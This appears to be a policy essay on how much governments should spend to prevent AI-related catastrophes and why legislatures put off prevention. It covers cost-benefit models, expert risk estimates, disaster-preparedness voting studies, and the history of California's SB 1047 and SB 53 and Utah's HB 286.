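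Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of national income people should spend if they care only about their own consumption and survival. They should keep spending until another dollar would do them as much good if they consumed it. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, this gives

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

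Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones measures the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a 1% risk of extinction, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of their income on reducing the risk.

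His full model usually gives much larger answers. The main case assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction in about a decade, that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. On average the best share was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs, but zero in a third of them. Spending nothing is also best in the main case if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is only a fifth as effective.

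These averages depend on the ranges that Jones chose. For example, he treated every risk between 0% and 2% as equally likely, and assumed that spending a year's GDP would remove between 0% and 99% of the removable risk. Even 1% of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, about 10,000 times the request for CAISI, and it's hard to see how such a small field could use that much money well. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is. His model is more convincing as an argument that current spending is too low than as a guide to how much to spend.

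A government also has to do this calculation for all the dangers together. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck found that each possible catastrophe affects how much it is worth paying to avoid the others, according to the American Economic Association. If a government considered each danger separately, studies of AI, pandemics and nuclear war could each justify spending 8% of national income.

### When the worst cases dominate

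The calculations so far each assume a single size of disaster, but an attack could do anything from trivial to enormous damage. Suppose a cyberattack could cost $1 billion, $10 billion, $100 billion and so on. If each loss on this list is a hundred times less likely than the one before, the larger attacks add less and less to the expected loss. If each is only ten times less likely, each adds the same amount, and the total keeps growing for as long as the list continues. Economists say losses of the second kind have a "fat tail".

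In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that ignorance can make the tail fatter. Researchers with little evidence about how bad an outcome could be have to leave some probability on very bad ones, and learning more may not remove it. Under his "dismal theorem", the expected loss can become infinite, so the standard test no longer gives a usable answer. Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under certain conditions, including a strong aversion to risk and a fat tail.

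Weitzman didn't think the infinite result described the real world. The loss also has a ceiling, such as the $4.8 quadrillion above, if an analyst counts only the deaths of people now alive. Although his argument doesn't establish how much governments should spend, it still gives them a reason to plan for more than the most likely attack, because rarer and larger attacks may account for most of the expected loss.

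### How far apart are the experts?

The table shows some of the probabilities people have proposed. Jones cites the survey, and Shulman and Thornley cite the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, the researcher Joseph Carlsmith and the forecasting website Metaculus. The tournament figures come from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament in 2022, and AI experts and "superforecasters" (people trained in forecasting methods) spent months trying to persuade each other. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates makes his own estimate and argues that averages are misleading here because a few very high values can pull them up.

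| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of over 2,500 AI researchers | Existential catastrophe from AI | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from AI within a century | 10% |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 | Over 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3%; middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
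| Superforecasters in the tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38%; a quarter gave 1% or more |
| Bates | Catastrophe from out-of-control AI | 1.6% |
| Metaculus | An engineered pathogen reduces the world's population by at least 10% within five years, by 2100 | 7.6% |

All of these estimates predate the AI models of 2026. Most concern human extinction or a permanent collapse, so they are little help in judging the chance that someone uses AI to shut down a hospital network. The disagreement still matters greatly for policy. Counting only American deaths at today's VSL, a measure that removed one-hundredth of the risk of extinction would be worth about $180 billion at the superforecasters' median and $1.4 trillion at the AI experts'. If the true risk is one in a million, it would be worth $48 million.

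### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on any of these numbers. Nobody can estimate the chance of extinction from past cases, because there are none. Scientists can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have observed many small impacts and understand the physics, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of how technology and government will develop. Their estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which varies enormously.

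Track records don't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was more accurate. A forecaster who greatly exaggerates rare dangers could therefore have an excellent record on elections and wars.

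They also suspect that the estimates are too high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take part in forecasts. People can also interpret the same estimate differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, put the risk at 15% and considered herself an optimist.

This is a strong argument against treating 3% as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Weitzman made a similar point in *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change*, calling the probability of disaster "non-negligible, even if this low probability is not objectively knowable". If nobody can estimate the danger from AI, nobody can be sure that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable objection to a ban, but a weaker one to funding research.

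Officials may not need a precise probability. A researcher commenting on an article by Marcus suggested first working out how high a risk would have to be to change a particular decision. Experts who disagree about whether the risk is 0.4% or 4% might then agree on a cheap measure that would be worthwhile even if the risk were 0.01%. They would still have to judge how much of the risk the measure would remove.

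The objection also applies less to hacking, because records of past cyberattacks give at least a starting point for estimating the cost of future ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, since people can later check which forecasters were right.

### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

Multiplying a large enough potential loss by almost any probability gives a frightening number. *Invading the Moon* (Healy, 2004) quotes a satirist who used this method to justify destroying the moon. The satirist put the expected cost of an attack by moon men at 1,500, compared with 200 for using up the Earth's nuclear weapons and 800 for the falling wreckage. Healy points out that Posner's book used much the same method.

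In one of Posner's cases, a particle accelerator creates a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could destroy the Earth. *The End of the World as*, in the Harvard Crimson, describes this risk as 600 expected deaths (a one-in-ten-million chance of killing 6 billion people). The physicists it consulted all rejected the calculation. One of them, Gary Feldman, said such an analysis is "only useful if the risk is non-zero".

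Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. The comparison is strongest against people who count everyone who might ever live, because the loss then has almost no limit. Shulman and Thornley agree that this approach goes too far. It could justify building underground colonies whose residents never leave, or taxing people heavily for a tiny reduction in risk, and they don't think voters would accept either. They avoid the problem by counting only the lives included in standard government analyses.

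Capping the size of the loss doesn't rule out invented dangers. Governments can ask for evidence of how the harm would happen, such as a test showing that a model can carry out a step of an attack. They also have to count the risks a precaution creates. Anyone who treats a tiny chance of moon men as a reason for a nuclear attack on the moon should also count the chance that the attack goes wrong, which seems considerably higher.

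Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, has proposed a precautionary rule for catastrophes that deals with both problems to some extent. When regulators can't assign probabilities to a catastrophe, he thinks they may sometimes choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They should still consider what the precaution costs and whether it could cause another catastrophe. He rejects a general rule of avoiding every possible harm, because precautions can cause harm too. His rule avoids false precision, but officials must still decide which worst cases to take seriously. They may also find that both acting and not acting have terrible worst cases, for example if restricting AI models left hospitals without a tool they needed against hackers.

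### What do restrictions cost?

Restricting a technology deprives people of its benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that nobody can reliably estimate how large those lost benefits are. Their May 2026 paper for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, uses encryption software as a cautionary example. The US government feared that criminals would use encryption, so it restricted exports of the software and wanted guaranteed access to private messages. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping.

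Kapoor and Narayanan also think that other developers would catch up with restricted frontier models within a few months. If so, a restriction would prevent harm only during those months, unless governments used the time to strengthen their defences.

The benefits of AI can justify taking some risk. In one paper, Jones considered an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. He found that people should accept a fairly large risk if the AI would also help them live longer. *'The AI Dilemma'*, a later extension of that work, shows that this conclusion is weaker if people can pause AI to make it safer, or if the economy would grow without it. Preventing disasters also protects the benefits because, as RAND notes, accidents and misuse reduce the value of AI.

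Suppose the Commerce Secretary suspends an AI model for 45 days, the longest a provisional order could last under the FRONTIER Act. If the model is worth $100 billion a year to its users, the suspension costs about $12 billion. An order meant to prevent an attack that would kill a million people is worth that cost if it lowers the probability of the attack by at least about 1 in 1,150. The Secretary would have little time for such a calculation, and the real cost might be lower because users could switch to another model.

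### Do future deaths count for less?

Agencies usually give less weight to costs and benefits that come later, because people prefer to have things sooner and could invest the money in the meantime. Shulman and Thornley report that the Environmental Protection Agency uses annual discount rates of 2% and 3%, while the White House office that reviews regulations tells agencies to use 3% and 7%.

The choice of discount rate matters little for a danger expected within a few years, but it matters a great deal for a distant one. If the $4.8 trillion benefit from cutting the probability by one in a thousand came 50 years from now, it would be worth about $1.8 trillion today at a 2% rate and only $160 billion at 7%. A high rate makes it easy to neglect dangers to people who are now children. Discounting isn't much of a reason to wait on the AI threats that governments are discussing, since attackers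 already use some of the tools. Shulman and Thornley's package passes a cost-benefit test even at 7%.

### Measures that make sense under most estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of extinction risk, but they want governments to adopt policies that would help even if that risk were negligible. *AI as Normal Technology* lists early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, more technical experts in government and better defences against known dangers. Their 2026 essay adds better screening of DNA orders and security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids. A hospital that fixes flaws in its software is safer from human hackers as well as AI, so the spending can be worthwhile without any forecast about AI.

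Shulman and Thornley make a similar case for their pandemic measures. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they expect the measures to cost. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, or roughly a 1% chance each year, so a cut of 0.2 points would mean preventing about one in five. The 1% figure comes from history, though the one-in-five reduction is still an assumption.

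Some measures are also worth funding because they reduce uncertainty. A new laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices might show that a costly restriction is unnecessary, or that it is urgent. Incident reports could do the same for hacking. Such evidence is most valuable when it could change an expensive decision, which is more likely because experts disagree widely.

Measures chosen because they help at almost any level of risk may still be inadequate if the risk is high. For example, early warnings and better hospital security would not stop a new pathogen from spreading. Someone who believes the tournament's higher estimates could reasonably support the whole list and still want limits on the most dangerous models. Kapoor and Narayanan want to strengthen society's defences first. They admit that this requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the federal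 government isn't known for managing these well. In May 2026 they found no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support.

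## Why do elected politicians put off prevention?

Governments neglected prevention long before AI. The United States has decades of records on where floods and hurricanes strike, yet it spends far more on responding to the damage than on preventing it. Since ignorance about a new technology can't explain this, some of the causes must lie in elections, budgets and how legislatures work. Natural disasters happen often enough for researchers to compare what politicians did with how people then voted, which nobody can yet do for AI-enabled attacks.

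### Do voters reward preparation?

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied federal disaster spending and presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in American counties outside Alaska. They sorted federal programmes into relief, which was mostly direct payments after a disaster, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, which included flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning. They then totalled each kind of spending by county over the three years before every election.

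Counties that receive a lot of relief may differ from others, including in how they usually vote, so Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself at other elections. They also allowed for anything that affected the whole country in a given year, such as a recession. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending, but that preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points. Across the country, that is roughly $27,000 per extra vote.

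Federal spending changed as these incentives would suggest. The table shows spending in 2008 dollars and excludes grants to fire departments, which mostly concerned terrorism.

| Election | Relief per person | Preparedness per person | Preparedness per dollar of relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | 28 cents |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | 14 cents |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | 3 cents |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | 5 cents |
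| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | 1 cent |

The trend doesn't prove that presidents were trying to win votes. But officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told Healy and Malhotra that the shift came partly from public criticism after big disasters, which had focused on failures to help the victims.

The study found little evidence that impatience explains the voters' behaviour. Relief in the final year before an election had about the same effect as relief over all three years. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term did no better than longer ones, and large projects did no better than small ones. Who got the money did matter. Voters rewarded relief paid to individuals but not relief for public purposes, such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending pays for public goods, so the study couldn't show whether voters would reward preparedness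 payments to individuals.

### What does a dollar of preparedness save?

Healy and Malhotra also estimated the benefits of preparedness that voters were giving up. Counties that received 1% more preparedness money over two election cycles later suffered about 0.105% less damage to property and crops. Damage in the three years before the 1996, 2000 and 2004 elections averaged $47 billion, so a 1% increase in preparedness spending ($6.7 million) prevented about $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar spent.

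A flood wall keeps working after the next election, but it wears out, and savings in the distant future are worth less today. Allowing 6% a year for wear and 4% for interest, the benefit shrinks by a factor of about 1.48 every four years. The total is then

7.37 / 1.48 + 7.37 / 1.48² + 7.37 / 1.48³ + … ≈ 15

So a dollar spent on preparedness saves about $15. This is rough, because the margin of error in the original estimate would allow anything from under $2 to about $13 per dollar in a single cycle, though even the low end would cover the cost. It is also an average, so if the government has already built the most urgent projects, the next dollar will save less.

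Malhotra later used these results in Good Authority to explain why the United States was so poorly equipped for a pandemic. The explanation is plausible, but the data covered only natural disasters.

### Voters may want prevention without hearing about it

Voters may want the government to prepare for disasters even if they don't reward it for doing so. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a survey of 2,932 American adults in 2021 and a second survey in 2023. In the first, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the opposite. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

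The respondents then judged imaginary governors running for re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Governors who did this for prevention gained 3.3 times as much extra support as those who did it for relief.

Both studies could be right, because the survey told people what each governor had done, while real voters see relief on the news and seldom hear about a stronger levee. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A legislator who believes this has little reason to publicize prevention.

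People can support prevention in a survey without paying for it, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures devoted to disaster preparedness on general election ballots. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. The sample is small, and some of the votes followed a disaster, but voters did agree to pay for some very expensive projects.

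In the late 1990s, FEMA tried to make preparation more visible through Project Impact, which gave 57 communities up to $1 million each and brought local businesses and leaders into the planning. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the White House, did 1.9 points better in those places than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra couldn't rule out other causes. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme had reportedly helped to limit the damage there.

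American voters now appear to care about AI as well. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* cites an NBC exit poll from November 2026 in which 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a major factor in their vote. Because the question combined AI with data centres, some of these voters may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than catastrophic risks from AI.

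In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, who co-wrote the survey study, tells officials that voters are unlikely to punish them for spending on prevention, as long as the spending isn't wasteful, both parties support the project, and officials explain what losses it would avoid. An AI testing institute would struggle to show that its spending isn't wasteful, because it usually can't point to an attack it has stopped.

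### Why an honest politician might avoid useful spending

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which voters don't know politicians' motives. In the model, voters' suspicion of waste could block even good projects.

In a simplified example, 80 out of 100 governors are honest and 20 want to steer public money to their friends. A fifth of the honest governors face a danger that justifies a big flood-control programme, so 16 of them propose one. All 20 dishonest governors propose one whether or not the danger justifies it. Dishonest governors therefore account for 20 of the 36 proposed programmes, or 56%. A voter who can't tell the programmes apart would do better with an unknown challenger, who has only a 20% chance of being dishonest. Honest governors who want another term will therefore drop their programmes, and any governor who still proposes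 one will look even more suspicious.

In the full model, voters are rational and know that incumbents spend too little on prevention. They still re-elect these incumbents at very high rates, and they would punish one who spent more.

The model shows that this could happen, but not how often it does. Healy and Malhotra found that voters didn't reward preparedness spending, but found no clear evidence that they punished it. Respondents in Gilens and colleagues' survey didn't consider the risk of misspent money a compelling reason to prefer relief. The problem could still be worse for AI, because anyone can look at a levee, but few voters can judge whether a test of a frontier model was worth the money.

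An independent commission could choose the projects, which would give voters less reason to suspect the governor. Commissions have a longer record with a related problem, in which a few people bear most of the burden of a policy.

### Costs for a few firms, benefits for everyone

Suppose a safety rule costs five companies $20 million each and is worth $1 to each of 340 million Americans. The benefits are more than three times the costs, but each company has $20 million at stake in the fight over the rule and each citizen has only $1. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little.

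This helps to explain who lobbies, but when the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues followed 98 policy disputes in Washington, they found only a weak relationship between a side's resources and its success. Defenders of existing policy had the advantage, which makes preventive measures harder to pass because they usually require a new policy.

Congress faced a similar problem with military bases. Closing a base saves each taxpayer a little but costs one town a lot, and for about a decade Congress prevented almost all major closures. In 1988 it had an independent commission draw up a list of closures that would take effect unless Congress rejected the whole list. Members could vote against the list to please their constituents without stopping the closures. Five rounds of this process between 1988 and 2005 closed more than 350 installations.

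A commission is less useful when lawmakers disagree about the goal. In 2010 Congress created a board to limit spending on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. If costs grew faster than a target, the board's savings plan would take effect automatically unless Congress passed a substitute. Nobody ever served on the board, cost growth stayed below the target, and Congress abolished the board in 2018. When Congress used a commission to close military bases, most members wanted to save money and argued about which bases to close. Members don't agree on whether to restrict AI models at all, so an AI commission with real power might also go unstaffed and be abolished.

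### Short terms and unreliable money

Members of the House are elected for two years, presidents for four and senators for six. A measure that prevents a disaster ten years from now gives them little to campaign on, and campaigning also takes time away from legislating. In September 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said that passing an AI bill before the November elections "would be impossible", and that it probably would be in the weeks after them too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

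The best evidence that short terms matter comes from Argentina, where a lottery in 1983 gave some members of the lower house two-year terms and others four-year terms. The economists Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi found that members with longer terms did more legislative work. But they measured general effort, not concern for the distant future. The American disaster data also suggest that finishing a project before the next election doesn't win votes, so longer terms alone might change little.

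Multi-year funding is a more practical remedy, because a programme's supporters don't have to win a budget fight every year. The bonds that voters approved in state referendums work this way, as does the British AISI's planned budget until 2029–30. But long commitments can still fall behind schedule. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees and expected to finish in 1978. Healy and Malhotra note that it later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was incomplete when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005.

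Governments can automatically tie prevention funding to spending that voters already reward, such as disaster relief. Under a 2018 law, FEMA can set aside up to 6% of what it expects to spend on certain disaster grants and use the money to prepare for future disasters. The prevention budget therefore grows with the relief budget, without a new vote in Congress. However, FEMA announced in April 2025 that it was ending the grant programme that used this money, and 20 states sued to save it.

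Even good formulas work only if officials are willing to spend the money. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to chair the House science committee, accuses agencies of withholding funds that Congress told them to spend. She proposes laws that are "more prescriptive on how money is spent", according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*.

### Small probabilities

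People often treat an unlikely disaster as if it could not happen. Healy and Malhotra cite research from the 1990s in which only 20% to 27% of households in high-risk flood areas, where the chance of a flood is at least 1% a year, had flood insurance. But some uninsured households may have found the insurance too expensive or expected the government to rescue them, so low coverage doesn't prove that they ignored the danger.

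People can also overreact. In laboratory studies, they tend to give a small probability too much weight when someone tells them the number, and too little when they learn it from experience. This may partly explain why concern rises after a disaster and then fades. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and other flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

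One remedy is to make a precaution compulsory, so that it doesn't depend on how worried people feel. Since 1973, federal law has required flood insurance for many mortgages in high-risk areas. Coverage was still low in the 1990s, which suggests that the requirement didn't work well, partly because lenders didn't always enforce it. Legislators could also decide in advance what evidence would oblige an agency to act, such as a model's success in a particular hacking test. Officials would then have less room to dismiss the danger. California's SB 53 lets developers set such thresholds themselves, so we can't learn from it how well thresholds set by legislators would work.

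### Acting before the facts are in

The British scholar David Collingridge described another difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, a government can change how it develops fairly cheaply but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies have invested in the technology and customers depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

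AI fits the description well. Two years ago, people knew it best for simple tasks such as research and making images, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A law on hacking by unsupervised AI would have required a lot of guesswork then. The danger is easier to demonstrate now, but nobody can recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

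The dilemma is a useful description, but researchers can't easily test it, and it has exceptions. Governments sometimes know enough to act early, as with the screening of DNA orders. Waiting may also not bring the expected knowledge. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits of frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". If she is right, governments that wait for the facts to become clear could wait indefinitely.

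Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily correct. A sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it, is one way to do this. It can persuade doubtful lawmakers to act on incomplete evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that they will later reconsider the law carefully. In 2001 Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. But the legal protections for sharing warnings about cyberattacks lapsed in 2025, although few people objected to them.

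Lawmakers can schedule a review without letting the law expire. California requires a state agency to assess whether SB 53's definitions need updating every year, starting by January 2027. The definitions will change only if the legislature acts on the agency's advice, and it is too early to know whether legislators will do so.

### Too few people who understand the subject

A member of the House can employ up to 18 permanent staff, who cover every subject before Congress and help constituents with problems such as delayed passports. Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the same year the House cut its committee staff by about a third. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a larger science and technology team in 2019.

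Congress is clearly short of staff, but it is much harder to show how many more preventive laws it would have passed with a larger staff. The Office of Technology Assessment produced respected reports, but critics complained that they often arrived too late to influence a vote. Better advice also doesn't give politicians a reason to follow it.

In November 2026, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group with more than two dozen members. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to respond to AI malfunctions by using its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to work out the cause and advise Congress. This is a quick, inexpensive way to get expertise, but some of it would come from the industry under investigation.

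Congress could also delegate the technical decisions. MeriTalk reports that Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, wants an independent technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration. Legislators would then have to agree on the agency's goals and powers, but not on every test.

### Committees that guard their territory

A committee chair controls the agenda, decides which bills reach a vote and can usually issue subpoenas (The Rio Times, *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape*, 2026). A chair who gives up jurisdiction over a subject loses some of that power. AI involves so many subjects that as many as eight committees would have had to consider the Great American AI Act, and any of them could have delayed it.

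After the November elections, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a select committee to bring together the Senate's work on AI. He thought too little had come of the AI working group Democrats had formed three years earlier. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* describes how other senators reacted. Chris Van Hollen, who was running for party leader, favoured a joint committee. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details, and Bernie Sanders, the likely chair of the health and labour committee, did not endorse the idea. Ted Cruz, the Republican who currently chairs the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

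There was similar resistance in the House. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, had declined to rule out a select panel. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. The House will formally decide in the rules it adopts in January, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen on 1 December, and Schumer had not said whether he supported a new committee.

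This episode is only modest evidence that turf wars delay prevention. The report about the House doesn't name the committee leaders, and chairs can have good reasons to object to a new committee. Their staff already know the subject, while a new committee would need months to hire staff and might lack the power to send bills to the floor.

A temporary committee has worked before. In June 2002 the House set up a select committee to combine the recommendations of 12 regular committees into one bill creating the Department of Homeland Security. The House passed the bill about five weeks later. But this was less than a year after the September 11 attacks, when few members wanted to be responsible for a delay, and the regular committees kept most of their authority. Two years later, the independent commission on the attacks counted 88 committees and subcommittees that oversaw the new department.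 Congress adopted much of the commission's advice, but not its recommendation to concentrate this oversight in one committee in each chamber.

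## Why have AI safety bills been vetoed, weakened or stalled?

Some AI safety bills pass committee and still fail. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2026 a Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent, but the bill died in the state Senate. Congress, meanwhile, has been debating whether a federal law should preempt, or override, state laws. Many opponents of these measures had money at stake, but several of their arguments are good.

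### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train. It also covered companies that spent at least $10 million modifying such a model, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to stop their models causing "severe harm" such as mass casualties, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). They would also have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to turn off any model they directly controlled. If a model they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have held them liable, according to Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

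The bill's supporters included Elon Musk and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In July 2024, Anthropic asked the legislature to hold companies responsible for causing catastrophes instead of enforcing rules before any harm occurred, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). After Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

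OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the California AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and San Francisco Public Press counts 165 companies and organizations that registered opposition. Some prominent Democrats also opposed it. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for the veto, which she said would help small entrepreneurs and academics, "not big tech", to dominate AI (Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024)).

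In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill determined which models to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. It also applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, but he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting.

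A year later Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which has the same problem. It also uses a computing threshold, reserves most of its duties for large companies, and takes no account of where people use a model. Newsom may have changed his mind about thresholds, or he may have cared more about how much SB 1047 demanded of developers.

### What Wiener gave up to pass SB 53

SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have. Most of the comparison below comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and the part on liability comes from MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

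| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties before training begins | Safety protocols, cybersecurity and a means of shutting the model down | None |
| Independent audits | Every year | None |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days in most cases |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
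| Liability for harm done by a model | Yes | No new liability |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047's maximum fine would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion, those maximums would have been ten times as high. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million regardless of training cost.

Wiener's SB 53 also lost provisions after he introduced it. San Francisco Public Press reports that an earlier version had fines of up to $10 million. An Assembly committee added yearly audits but delayed them until 2030 so that enough auditing firms would exist (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee). Legislators later removed the audits. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that catching a company that broke its own safety rules would then depend almost entirely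 on insiders speaking up. But it also predicted that the published rules would help courts decide what counts as reasonable care in later lawsuits.

The concessions seem to have worked politically, since Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and Newsom signed it. But they may not be permanent, as Illinois put both the yearly audit and the 72-hour deadline into its own law in July 2026, less than two years after Newsom's veto.

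### Utah's HB 286

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked in sales at Google, proposed HB 286, a bill much like SB 53. It covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and placed its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. If a chatbot had a million monthly users and children could foreseeably use it, its developer would also have needed a child protection plan. Employees who reported problems would have gained a right to sue.

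On 12 February 2026 the White House told the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the Senate. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

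The letter probably contributed to the bill's failure, but nobody can be sure how much. Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year, so a bill that runs into trouble in February has little time to recover. Fiefia's voters don't seem to have minded the bill. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, though voters may have chosen him for other reasons.

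Wiener could win over some of SB 1047's opponents by removing the parts they disliked most. HB 286 had no audits or shutdown requirement to remove. The White House apparently objected to a state regulating frontier developers at all, so no amendment could have resolved its objection.

Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, compared 385 AI bills across the 50 states and found that states that were Republican-leaning, older or poorer tended to introduce few. They concluded that a lack of money and staff holds some states back, while others could act but object to regulation. Neither explanation fits HB 286 well, because the decisive objection seems to have come from the federal government.

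### The fight over preemption

The White House had already tried to stop state AI laws through Congress. In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on them to a large budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Senators were less united than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clear it would fail, and he has since joined talks on a Senate bill that would override state laws, as Stan reports.

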